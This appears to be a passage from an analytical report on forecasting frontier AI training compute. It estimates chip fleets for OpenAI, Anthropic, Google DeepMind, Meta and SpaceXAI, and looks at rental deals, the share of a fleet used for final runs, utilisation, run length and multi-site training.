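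Data-centre estimates still have large errors and gaps. An estimate by You and colleagues overstated the number of Trainium2 chips at Amazon's two campuses by about a quarter. Their figure for the Mississippi site was six months old at the time, and they had warned that it might be too low. In early 2026, Epoch's data-centre tracking covered only a minority of the world's AI compute. A hyperscaler that spreads its chips over many ordinary sites could expand a great deal without appearing in Epoch's data.

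Permits for buildings and power equipment can come before the chips, and they are best for setting an upper limit on the capacity a site could eventually run. Later images help to date when the site could have started running, since a company may build more slowly than its permits allow, or finish a building and wait months for a grid connection.

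## From chip owners to the developers that train frontier models

Once a cluster is running, a forecaster still needs to know whether it will train any models and, if so, whose. The data on chip owners can't show this.

### Tenants and parent companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, calls the company's approach "partnering rather than owning" (*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026) but only $482 million on property and equipment (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Its capital spending was about a twentieth of its compute spending, so capital spending gives almost no indication of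 how many chips Anthropic uses.

Cloud companies' chips are hard to attribute to a single developer, partly because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each signed contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Microsoft acquires an extra 100,000 chips, they could go to either developer, to Microsoft's own products or to its many smaller customers. Some companies also rent out chips while renting others. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent others from SpaceX.

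Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI labs use, but the labs share them with the rest of each company. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that the share would be slightly higher in 2026. The cloud half includes chips that customers rent and chips that run Gemini models for businesses. The other half supports Google DeepMind's research, the consumer version of Gemini, and older products such as search and advertising.

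Meta needs many of its chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These systems support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has a strong reason to keep giving them chips. It told investors in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders, rather than generative AI.

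### Colossus 1

xAI looked like a much easier case, because it owned its chips and trained its own models on them. Elon Musk has said that its Colossus 1 site in Memphis contains 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*. A GB200 has the same peak rate as a B200, so the site's computing power is:

150,000 + 50,000 + (30,000 × 2.53) = 276,000 H100e

The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 were running by September 2024. For the next 20 months, a forecaster could reasonably have assumed that the whole site was available for xAI's models. Then in May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026).

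Colossus 1 was equivalent to 23% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and to 43% of what xAI used. Anthropic started using the Colossus 1 chips within weeks of signing the contract, without any new purchase. The chips had been in the sales figures under xAI's name since 2024 and 2025, so the data on chip owners showed no advance sign of one of the largest changes in any developer's compute that year.

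The arrangement has since grown. Anthropic now expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, probably in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Neither company has said how many chips this covers. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. At the same price per H100e, Anthropic's $3.1 billion would rent about 940,000 H100e. This estimate is rough because the two companies may pay quite different prices.

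Anthropic could also lose this capacity quickly. The agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk thinks Anthropic is unlikely to stop renting, but these chips aren't certain to be available for a training run in late 2027.

SpaceX still has plenty of chips for its own lab, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus sites had 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, or about 1.1 million without Colossus 1. Google's rental would start in October and take about a quarter of that, but SpaceX is also adding chips to Colossus 2.

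### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

When purchase data don't show which chips a developer uses, a forecaster can start from the developer's own disclosures. OpenAI's are the best. Its CFO, Sarah Friar, reported that the company had 0.2 GW of compute in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures.

As with CoreWeave, the conversion depends on how much power each type of chip needs. At 1,454 W per H100, a megawatt supports about 690 H100e. For a GB200, Epoch AI starts from 1,833 W of server power and adds about 14% for other computing equipment. That gives 2,090 W per chip, or about 1,210 H100e per megawatt.

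OpenAI doesn't disclose its mix of chips, so Epoch again uses the mix that Nvidia was selling outside China, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.

The estimate for 2025, when OpenAI added 1.3 GW, depends heavily on the chip mix. Assuming OpenAI kept its earlier chips, it would have ended the year with about 1.3 million H100e if it added only Hoppers, or almost 2 million if it added only GB200s. Epoch's median of 1.74 million is about two thirds of the way between them.

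| End of year | Power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

OpenAI's electric power roughly tripled each year, while its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and compute 17-fold. OpenAI seems to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the starting point, its power at the end of 2023, could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

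OpenAI's power figures may also include cooling and other losses, though Epoch gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment. If they do include those losses, the power available for computing was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch thinks the figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting those chips might raise the figures by up to a quarter, but OpenAI can't reassign them to research, so it makes sense to exclude them from a forecast of training compute.

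Spending provides a useful check. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the bill was growing quickly, its annual rate at the end of 2025 was well above $16.3 billion. With steady exponential growth, it would have been about $24 billion. The conversion is then:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate from power. At $24 billion a year, that implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, which is plausible for 2025. The agreement is fairly convincing because one method depends on the power needs of chips and the other on rental prices. The estimates were further apart for the end of 2024, when the spending model gave 506,000 H100e, about 30% more than the power model. Epoch prefers the power model because it needs fewer assumptions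 to estimate the December fleet from a year's total.

OpenAI's next disclosure will be harder to convert because Nvidia's sales mix will cover a shrinking part of OpenAI's fleet. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to rent 457 MW of AMD capacity for six years from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is almost a quarter of all the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also signed deals for its own Broadcom chip and Amazon's Trainium.

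### Estimates for five developers

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from the users data released in September 2026. The last column is the upper bound of each 90% interval for 2025 divided by the lower bound.

| Developer | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% interval for 2025 | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
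| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.3 |

(The SpaceXAI figures come from Epoch's methodology. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower median of 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000.)

The order is very different from the order of owners. Google's lab may have had less compute than OpenAI, despite Google's far larger holdings.

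SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has disclosed so much about its chips. Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running on 31 December, which is the main uncertainty.

For Anthropic, Epoch relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI might have been biased or wrong about a competitor, so Epoch allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch also assumes that Trainium2 chips used about half of the power. These chips deliver about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for Anthropic's other chips, so raising their share of the power from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%.

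Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had about 74% as much power according to the memo. If its spending grew steadily from $2.5 billion in 2024, the annual rate would have reached about $10.8 billion by December. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for only 720,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of Epoch's interval. But Anthropic's custom chips are probably cheaper, and its spending may have risen sharply late in the year. Amazon's data centres also support the higher estimate, because the two large campuses associated with Anthropic supplied perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting any of its Nvidia chips or TPUs.

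The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are the widest because neither company discloses how much of its compute goes to its lab. Epoch first estimates Google's running chips at 3.42 million H100e. It then assumes that DeepMind used about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which gives:

(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46% of Google's running chips

Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's compute. If another 50% went to Google Cloud, only 10% would remain for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else, which seems too little. One of the figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

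Epoch's range for DeepMind's overall share is 32 to 67%. Even if a forecaster knew exactly how many chips Google had running, the estimate for DeepMind would still range from 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e, which is almost as wide as the published interval. Better data on Google's purchases would therefore do little to improve the estimate.

It is also unclear how many of Meta's chips its lab uses. Epoch estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e running and that its lab used between 33% and 81% of them. In mid-2025, some analysts thought 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendation systems, but Meta began recruiting heavily for frontier AI that year and may have moved chips to its lab. Epoch also adds about 90,000 H100e (range: zero to 280,000) for chips that Meta rented from other companies.

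### Contracts and disclosures since September 2026

Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025. More recent news suggests rapid growth, although much of it concerns money or power that will arrive years later.

Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute and chips through 2045, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. A few weeks earlier, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported a much lower total, and Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the same filing and got roughly $800 billion. Whichever total is right, it covers nearly two decades and can't be converted into the compute available for the next model. OpenAI raised its planned compute spending from about $600 billion to $856 billion between February and July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's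 deck says $856bn*, but that figure can't be converted into compute for its next model either.

Anthropic's quarterly bill is a better guide because it records the cost of compute when the capacity becomes available. The bill rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). But some of the increase reflects higher prices, because Anthropic buys more expensive short-term compute when it runs out of long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) puts this short-term compute at $5.0 billion for a single quarter. Dividing such a bill by the usual long-term price would overestimate the number of chips.

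Power is again more useful, though Anthropic didn't disclose it in its filing. People familiar with Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. If the 2.1 GW added since the end of 2025 averaged 1,210 H100e per megawatt, as GB200s do, Anthropic would finish 2026 with about 3.7 million H100e, three times as much as a year earlier.

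The best evidence for OpenAI is its president's testimony that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Since computing power is also getting cheaper, Epoch expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple. This suggests OpenAI will have at least 5.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026.

The distinction between chip owners and users may become less clear at Anthropic. Besides its orders from Broadcom, it now buys some chips directly from Nvidia and AMD for data centres that other companies will build and operate, according to The Indian Express. Those chips would be easier to link to Anthropic than those it rents from a cloud company. OpenAI is still mainly a tenant, and in August it leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

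### How developers can grow faster than the supply of chips

Adding up the medians in the table gives about 1.5 million H100e for the five developers at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later. Their compute grew about fourfold while the world's stock tripled. They could do this because they used only a minority of the world's chips and were able to increase their share:

growth of developers' compute = growth of world stock × growth of their share

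If the developers' compute quadruples each year while the total chip stock triples, their share of the stock has to grow by a third each year. A 20% share would reach 27% after one year and 36% after two. Epoch AI uses this example for OpenAI and Anthropic, which together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. From 20%, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

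The developers' share of new chips must be even higher than their share of all chips. Suppose the world has 100 chips and the two developers use 20. A year later the world has 300 and they use 80, so they have taken 60 of the 200 new chips, or 30%. The table continues this calculation and repeats it for a world stock that grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales.

| Year | Share of all chips, stock grows 3-fold | Share of new chips needed | Share of all chips, stock grows 2.5-fold | Share of new chips needed |
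|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 82% | 102% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | – | – |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | – | – |

If the stock of chips triples each year, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing fourfold a year for five years before they needed more than all of the new chips. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that limit in the third year, or 2028 if counting from the end of 2025. A small change in the growth of purchases can shift the date they reach the limit by about three years.

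In practice, total purchases would start to limit OpenAI and Anthropic earlier. Other companies hold many chips under long contracts, Chinese companies need their own, and Google and Meta will keep using chips to run their advertising systems. If these other users kept half of all new chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach the limit in 2027 with 2.5-fold growth in the chip stock, or in 2028 with threefold growth.

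OpenAI and Anthropic's compute seems to be growing more slowly in 2026 than in this example, which would delay the limit. By the estimates above, they will have roughly 9 million H100e between them at the end of the year. If about 40 million H100e are running worldwide by then, their share will have risen from 18% to 22%, and they will have taken about a quarter of the chips that started running during the year. At the same growth rates, they wouldn't need half of the new chips until around 2030.

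The limit is much closer for all five developers together, because they already used about 38% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the group would need 76% of new chips in 2026 and 122% in 2027 to grow fourfold a year. They can't all keep growing at that rate unless chip production speeds up or Google and Meta move existing chips from other work to their labs. Renting from each other doesn't raise the group's total, which stayed the same when Anthropic took over Colossus 1.

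Once the leading developers can't increase their share of the world's AI compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. To sustain fourfold annual growth after that, the industry would have to buy four times as much computing power each year as the year before. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective annually, so spending would need to roughly triple each year. Epoch expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and thinks growth that fast would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

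While OpenAI and Anthropic can still take chips from other users, a slowdown in worldwide chip purchases may have little effect on their next models, and their rental contracts are more informative than purchase figures. Worldwide purchases matter more as fewer chips remain for them to take. Rising rental prices could help show when that is happening. Epoch reported that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, though a temporary shortage of power or finished data centres could also raise prices.

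Chipmakers' production plans are a less reliable guide to when the limit will arrive. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who added up their plans could overestimate both how many chips the industry will make and how many these developers will use.

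## From a developer's chips to the size of one training run

Some of a developer's chips serve users, others run experiments, and only part of the rest is used for the final training run. That share is usually harder to estimate than the chips' speed or the run's duration.

### The formula

A forecaster who starts from all the chips a developer uses needs one more factor than in the simple product of chips, speed, utilisation and time:

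C = N × s × F × U × T

- *C* is the training compute in FLOP.
- *N* is the number of chips in the developer's fleet.
- *s* is the share of the fleet that works on the run.
- *F* is the peak FLOP/s of one chip.
- *U* is the utilisation.
- *T* is the duration of the run in seconds.

Suppose a developer has 400,000 H100s and assigns a quarter of them to a run. Each of those 100,000 chips has a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a utilisation of 35%, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run comes to:

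100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about three fifths of the compute used to train Grok 4. *N* can also be measured in H100e, as long as *F* is the H100's rate.

### Utilisation

No run reaches the peak rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. This range is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and they would normally assume more for the H100 itself. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) uses 30% in one calculation and 40% in another. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but 30 to 40% seems a reasonable starting point for pre-training on H100s.

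Utilisation is much lower in reinforcement learning (RL), where the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how well each attempt scored. Most of the computation in RL goes into generating attempts, which is inference, and inference uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

RL can therefore take up a lot of chip time while adding few FLOP. Suppose a run spends half its time on pre-training at 35% utilisation and half on RL at 10%. Its average utilisation is 22.5%, so it performs 36% fewer operations than if it had spent all its time on pre-training. If a second run uses the same number of FLOP in both stages, RL takes 78% of the time and average utilisation drops to 16%. A forecaster who assumed 35% for all of this second run would overestimate its training compute by a factor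 of more than two.

### How long a run can last

Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it appeared. Their typical training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

This can't continue for long, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a developer wants to finish by a certain date and has to settle on its methods and hardware at the start. If chips and algorithms together improve *g*-fold a year, starting *T* years before the deadline gives a result proportional to:

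T × g^(−T)

This is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. By Epoch's median estimates, algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so *g* is about 4.05 and the best duration is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's published median is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. On current trends, the largest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch's interval for the date is August 2025 to September 2029.

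Developers have little reason to extend runs to the limit. By the same formula, a five-month run achieves 88% of the best possible result and a 100-day run achieves 71%. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the best duration would be less than six months. Duration could therefore stop growing well before 2027, and any further growth in training compute would have to come from the other factors.

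Estimates for recent large runs are still well short of nine months. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days but cites no source for the figure.

The number of chips may also change during a run. Epoch believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips to a run already under way. If so, *N × s* should be an average over the run, and a large delivery could raise the compute of a model already in training.

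### How much of the fleet trains the final model

A developer divides its compute between serving users and research and development (R&D). R&D includes experiments, mostly small training runs that test an idea before the developer uses it at full scale. It also includes generating synthetic data, which is text that existing models write for a new one to learn from, and training models the developer never releases. The rest goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu count both pre-training and the later stages, including RL, as part of a final run.

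The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to documents it shared with investors, it spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that only part of the research cost was counted in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so the full research cost would be $2 billion. Compute for R&D would then be $5 billion, or 74% of the total.

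Epoch then estimated what the final runs cost. It included the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 was the largest. Epoch estimated that it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric middle of each range:

63,000 H100s × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = $390 million

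GPT-4o and the other models add comparatively little, bringing the total to roughly $500 million. Final runs therefore took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If OpenAI's accountants spread the cost of research compute over four years, R&D spending was $7 billion and the share was about 7%.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

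| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is higher largely because of Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Z.ai's true share may be lower than the table shows, since its R&D figure leaves out the cost of hardware it owns. A company that copies methods others have tested should need fewer experiments and could spend more on final runs, but three developers are too few to show whether this happens.

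These are shares of spending, and final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. If final runs took 10% of the spending and achieved 35% utilisation while everything else achieved 20%, they would account for 16% of the FLOP.

Dean divides OpenAI's 2024 compute very differently, with 40% for training runs, 20% for synthetic data, 4% for research experiments and 33% for serving users. His 40% includes RL and attempts to scale up that never led to a release, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch's estimate that final runs were only about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending. If Epoch is right, a forecaster who used 40% for final runs would expect a run almost six times too large. Epoch's estimate has more evidence behind it, and Dean describes his own breakdown as a best guess. His breakdown may be most useful as a reminder that synthetic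 data could take up a large share of compute that outsiders can't see.

### From a yearly share to the share during a run

A yearly share can't go straight into the formula, because *s* is the share of the fleet while the run is in progress. A run that uses 30% of the chips for four months takes only 10% of the year's chip time. If a single run accounts for most of a developer's spending on final runs, then approximately:

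s = (R&D share of compute × final runs' share of R&D) ÷ fraction of the year the run lasts

For OpenAI in 2024, this gives (0.74 × 0.096) ÷ 0.33, or about 21%.

The chip counts suggest a somewhat larger share. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily from 103,000 to 386,000 H100e during the year, it had about 210,000 H100e in the middle of the run. GPT-4.5 would then have used 30% of the fleet, or 19 to 48% given the range of estimates for its cluster's size. Since the two methods use different evidence, 20 to 30% is a fairly well-supported estimate for that run.

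R&D's share of OpenAI's compute has fallen since then. In 2025 the company spent about half of its compute budget on R&D and half on inference, according to Epoch AI. Its fleet grew 4.5-fold that year. If the yearly shares also apply to the chips it had each December, its R&D compute grew only threefold, from about 290,000 to 870,000 H100e. In that case, a forecaster who assumed that R&D compute grew as fast as the fleet would have overestimated it by about half.

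Evidence from the other large developers covers only the division between R&D and inference, or the size of a single cluster:

- **Anthropic** spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. That is 60% of the $6.8 billion it reportedly paid for cloud compute. Tom's Hardware's report on its stock-market filing says that most of its compute still goes to R&D.
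- **Google** spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", most of which is shared AI research. OpenAI's R&D expenses were about $19 billion. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that Google DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for R&D, which would be more than 60% of its compute.
- **Meta** had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models in late 2024. This was about 15% of the whole company's AI compute but 40% of what its AI lab used.

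Meta's example also shows why a forecaster has to match *s* to *N*. The largest run on that cluster had *s* = 15% if *N* is everything Meta owns, but *s* = 40% if *N* is only the lab's compute.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's fleet roughly doubled between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025. A forecaster who kept *s* constant would have expected its next flagship model to take about twice as much training compute as one trained at the end of 2024. Earlier GPT models pointed to an even larger increase. Each had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

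But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute was most useful. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which includes RL and any other training after pre-training. Then researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute because post-training was so small.

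Epoch estimates that the new methods could match the performance of an older model with about a tenth of the pre-training. As an illustration, it compares two ways of reaching the same performance:

| Method | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

(The $200 million is a round number for the comparison, lower than the middle of Epoch's own range for GPT-4.5.)

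This explains why OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, more compute per experiment, and suitable tasks and data, which take time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at coding, people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023, and GPT-4.5 had disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

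OpenAI still used its growing fleet. Epoch expected the company's R&D compute spending to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025, and later estimated it at around $8 billion. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. In the formula, *N* rose, but *s* fell by more. A run with as many chips as GPT-4.5's would have used only about 8% of OpenAI's fleet in mid-2025.

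The same thing happened, less dramatically, at other companies. Most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year over that period, but the largest models weren't always the best. Forecasters need to decide whether to predict the size of the largest run or the compute used to train the best model, because the two can differ by several years of growth.

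### What happened with GPT-6

Epoch thought GPT-5 would be an exception. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute by as much as tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and further growth would mean increasing the whole training budget. Epoch expected this to happen within about a year and concluded that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

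The prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for pre-training. Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

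If these were GB200s, 100,000 of them would supply 253,000 H100e. At 35% utilisation over the 90 to 120 days that Infobae gives, Astra's pre-training would have taken 7 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The same method gives about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, so Astra's pre-training was probably three to four times as large.

OpenAI's fleet grew much faster than that. It had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and about 3 million by mid-2026, if it was on course for 5.2 million at the end of 2026. Astra's pre-training would then have used 8 to 15% of the fleet, compared with 20 to 30% for GPT-4.5. So *s* stayed below its earlier level even though OpenAI returned to larger runs. RL may explain part of the difference, since Clark's figure covers only pre-training and OpenAI hasn't said how many chips it used afterwards.

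After GPT-5, forecasters could reasonably have said that OpenAI had enough chips for a much larger training run, but they couldn't have predicted from the number of chips when OpenAI would choose to do one.

### Why fleets with the same H100e can differ

Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The measure can still mislead forecasters in several ways.

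The peak rate is the first number to check, because it depends on the number format used in training. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. If the 100,000 H100s in the example trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the result would be 6 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because the chips still have to wait for data. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit training unless the developer says otherwise, and they treat only MiniMax-M2 in their sample as an 8-bit model. This assumption is cautious when a developer discloses little, but it could make *F* too low by a factor of up to two.

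The format also affects the H100e count for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. A chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no faster 8-bit mode counts as half an H100e, because Epoch compares it with the H100's 8-bit rate. In a 16-bit training run, it could do as much work as an H100.

Memory matters more as RL takes up a larger part of training. To generate each piece of text, a chip must load the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and a record of the text so far. Dean therefore measures inference capacity by memory bandwidth. On his figures, an H200 has 1.3 times an H100's bandwidth, while a B200 has 2.2 times an H100's bandwidth and 2.53 times its peak rate. A fleet of H200s could generate RL attempts about a third faster than an equal number of H100s, but an H100e total would not reflect the difference.

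Memory capacity can also be a limit. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations fill a chip's fast memory and force the system to move data to slower storage. RL on long tasks probably has the same problem.

Fast links between chips let them work on one model without long waits. The H800 and H100 count equally in H100e because they have the same peak rate, but Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for the H800 because its memory and links are slower. The effect can be much larger in inference. NVIDIA claims that a rack of 72 GB300 chips can run up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as its older H200s, and attributes this to the connections within the rack. Measured in H100e, the GB300s provide only about 1.6 times as much compute per megawatt. NVIDIA's figure is a vendor claim about one model with strict speed requirements, so it is an upper limit rather than a typical gain.

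Some chips aren't much use for a frontier training run. Dean lists Cerebras's WSE-3 as an inference chip, with 5,800 times the H100's memory bandwidth but only 44 GB of memory. Epoch AI also assumes that developers will no longer train frontier models on the older Nvidia A100 or Google TPU v4, because more than seven months had passed since the last such run and gaps that long are rare. Developers can still use these older chips for inference and small experiments.

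Leaving out old chips changes the estimate very little for a fast-growing developer. Even if OpenAI had retired from training all the chips it had at the end of 2023, it would have lost only 6% of its compute at the end of 2025. New chips designed for inference could matter more, because they increase *N* but allow a larger training run only by freeing other chips from serving users.

### When separate sites can work on one run

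A large fleet is usually spread over many data centres, and the links between them are much slower than those inside a cluster. Whether chips at two sites can work on one run depends on how much data they have to exchange.

In pre-training, a developer normally runs many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips and processing different text. At the end of each step, the developer's software combines the parameter changes each copy has calculated, so that all the copies start the next step with the same values. Two sites can share a run if each holds complete copies and the link between them can carry the changes quickly enough.

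Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the software sends each change as a 16-bit number. Each site has to send 16 trillion bits per step. If a step takes 20 seconds of computing and the exchange happens afterwards, the effect of the link is:

| Link between the sites | Time to exchange | Total time per step | Loss of utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion bits per second | 16 seconds | 36 seconds | 44% |
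| 10 trillion bits per second | 1.6 seconds | 21.6 seconds | 7% |

(These numbers are for illustration. Developers can reduce the loss by starting the exchange before the computing has finished.)

Two equal sites together would do only 11% more work than one alone with the slower link, and 85% more with the faster one. Distance matters much less than link speed, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of optical fibre in about five milliseconds. It would matter if the developer split a single copy of the model between sites, since the parts would have to exchange data many times within each step.

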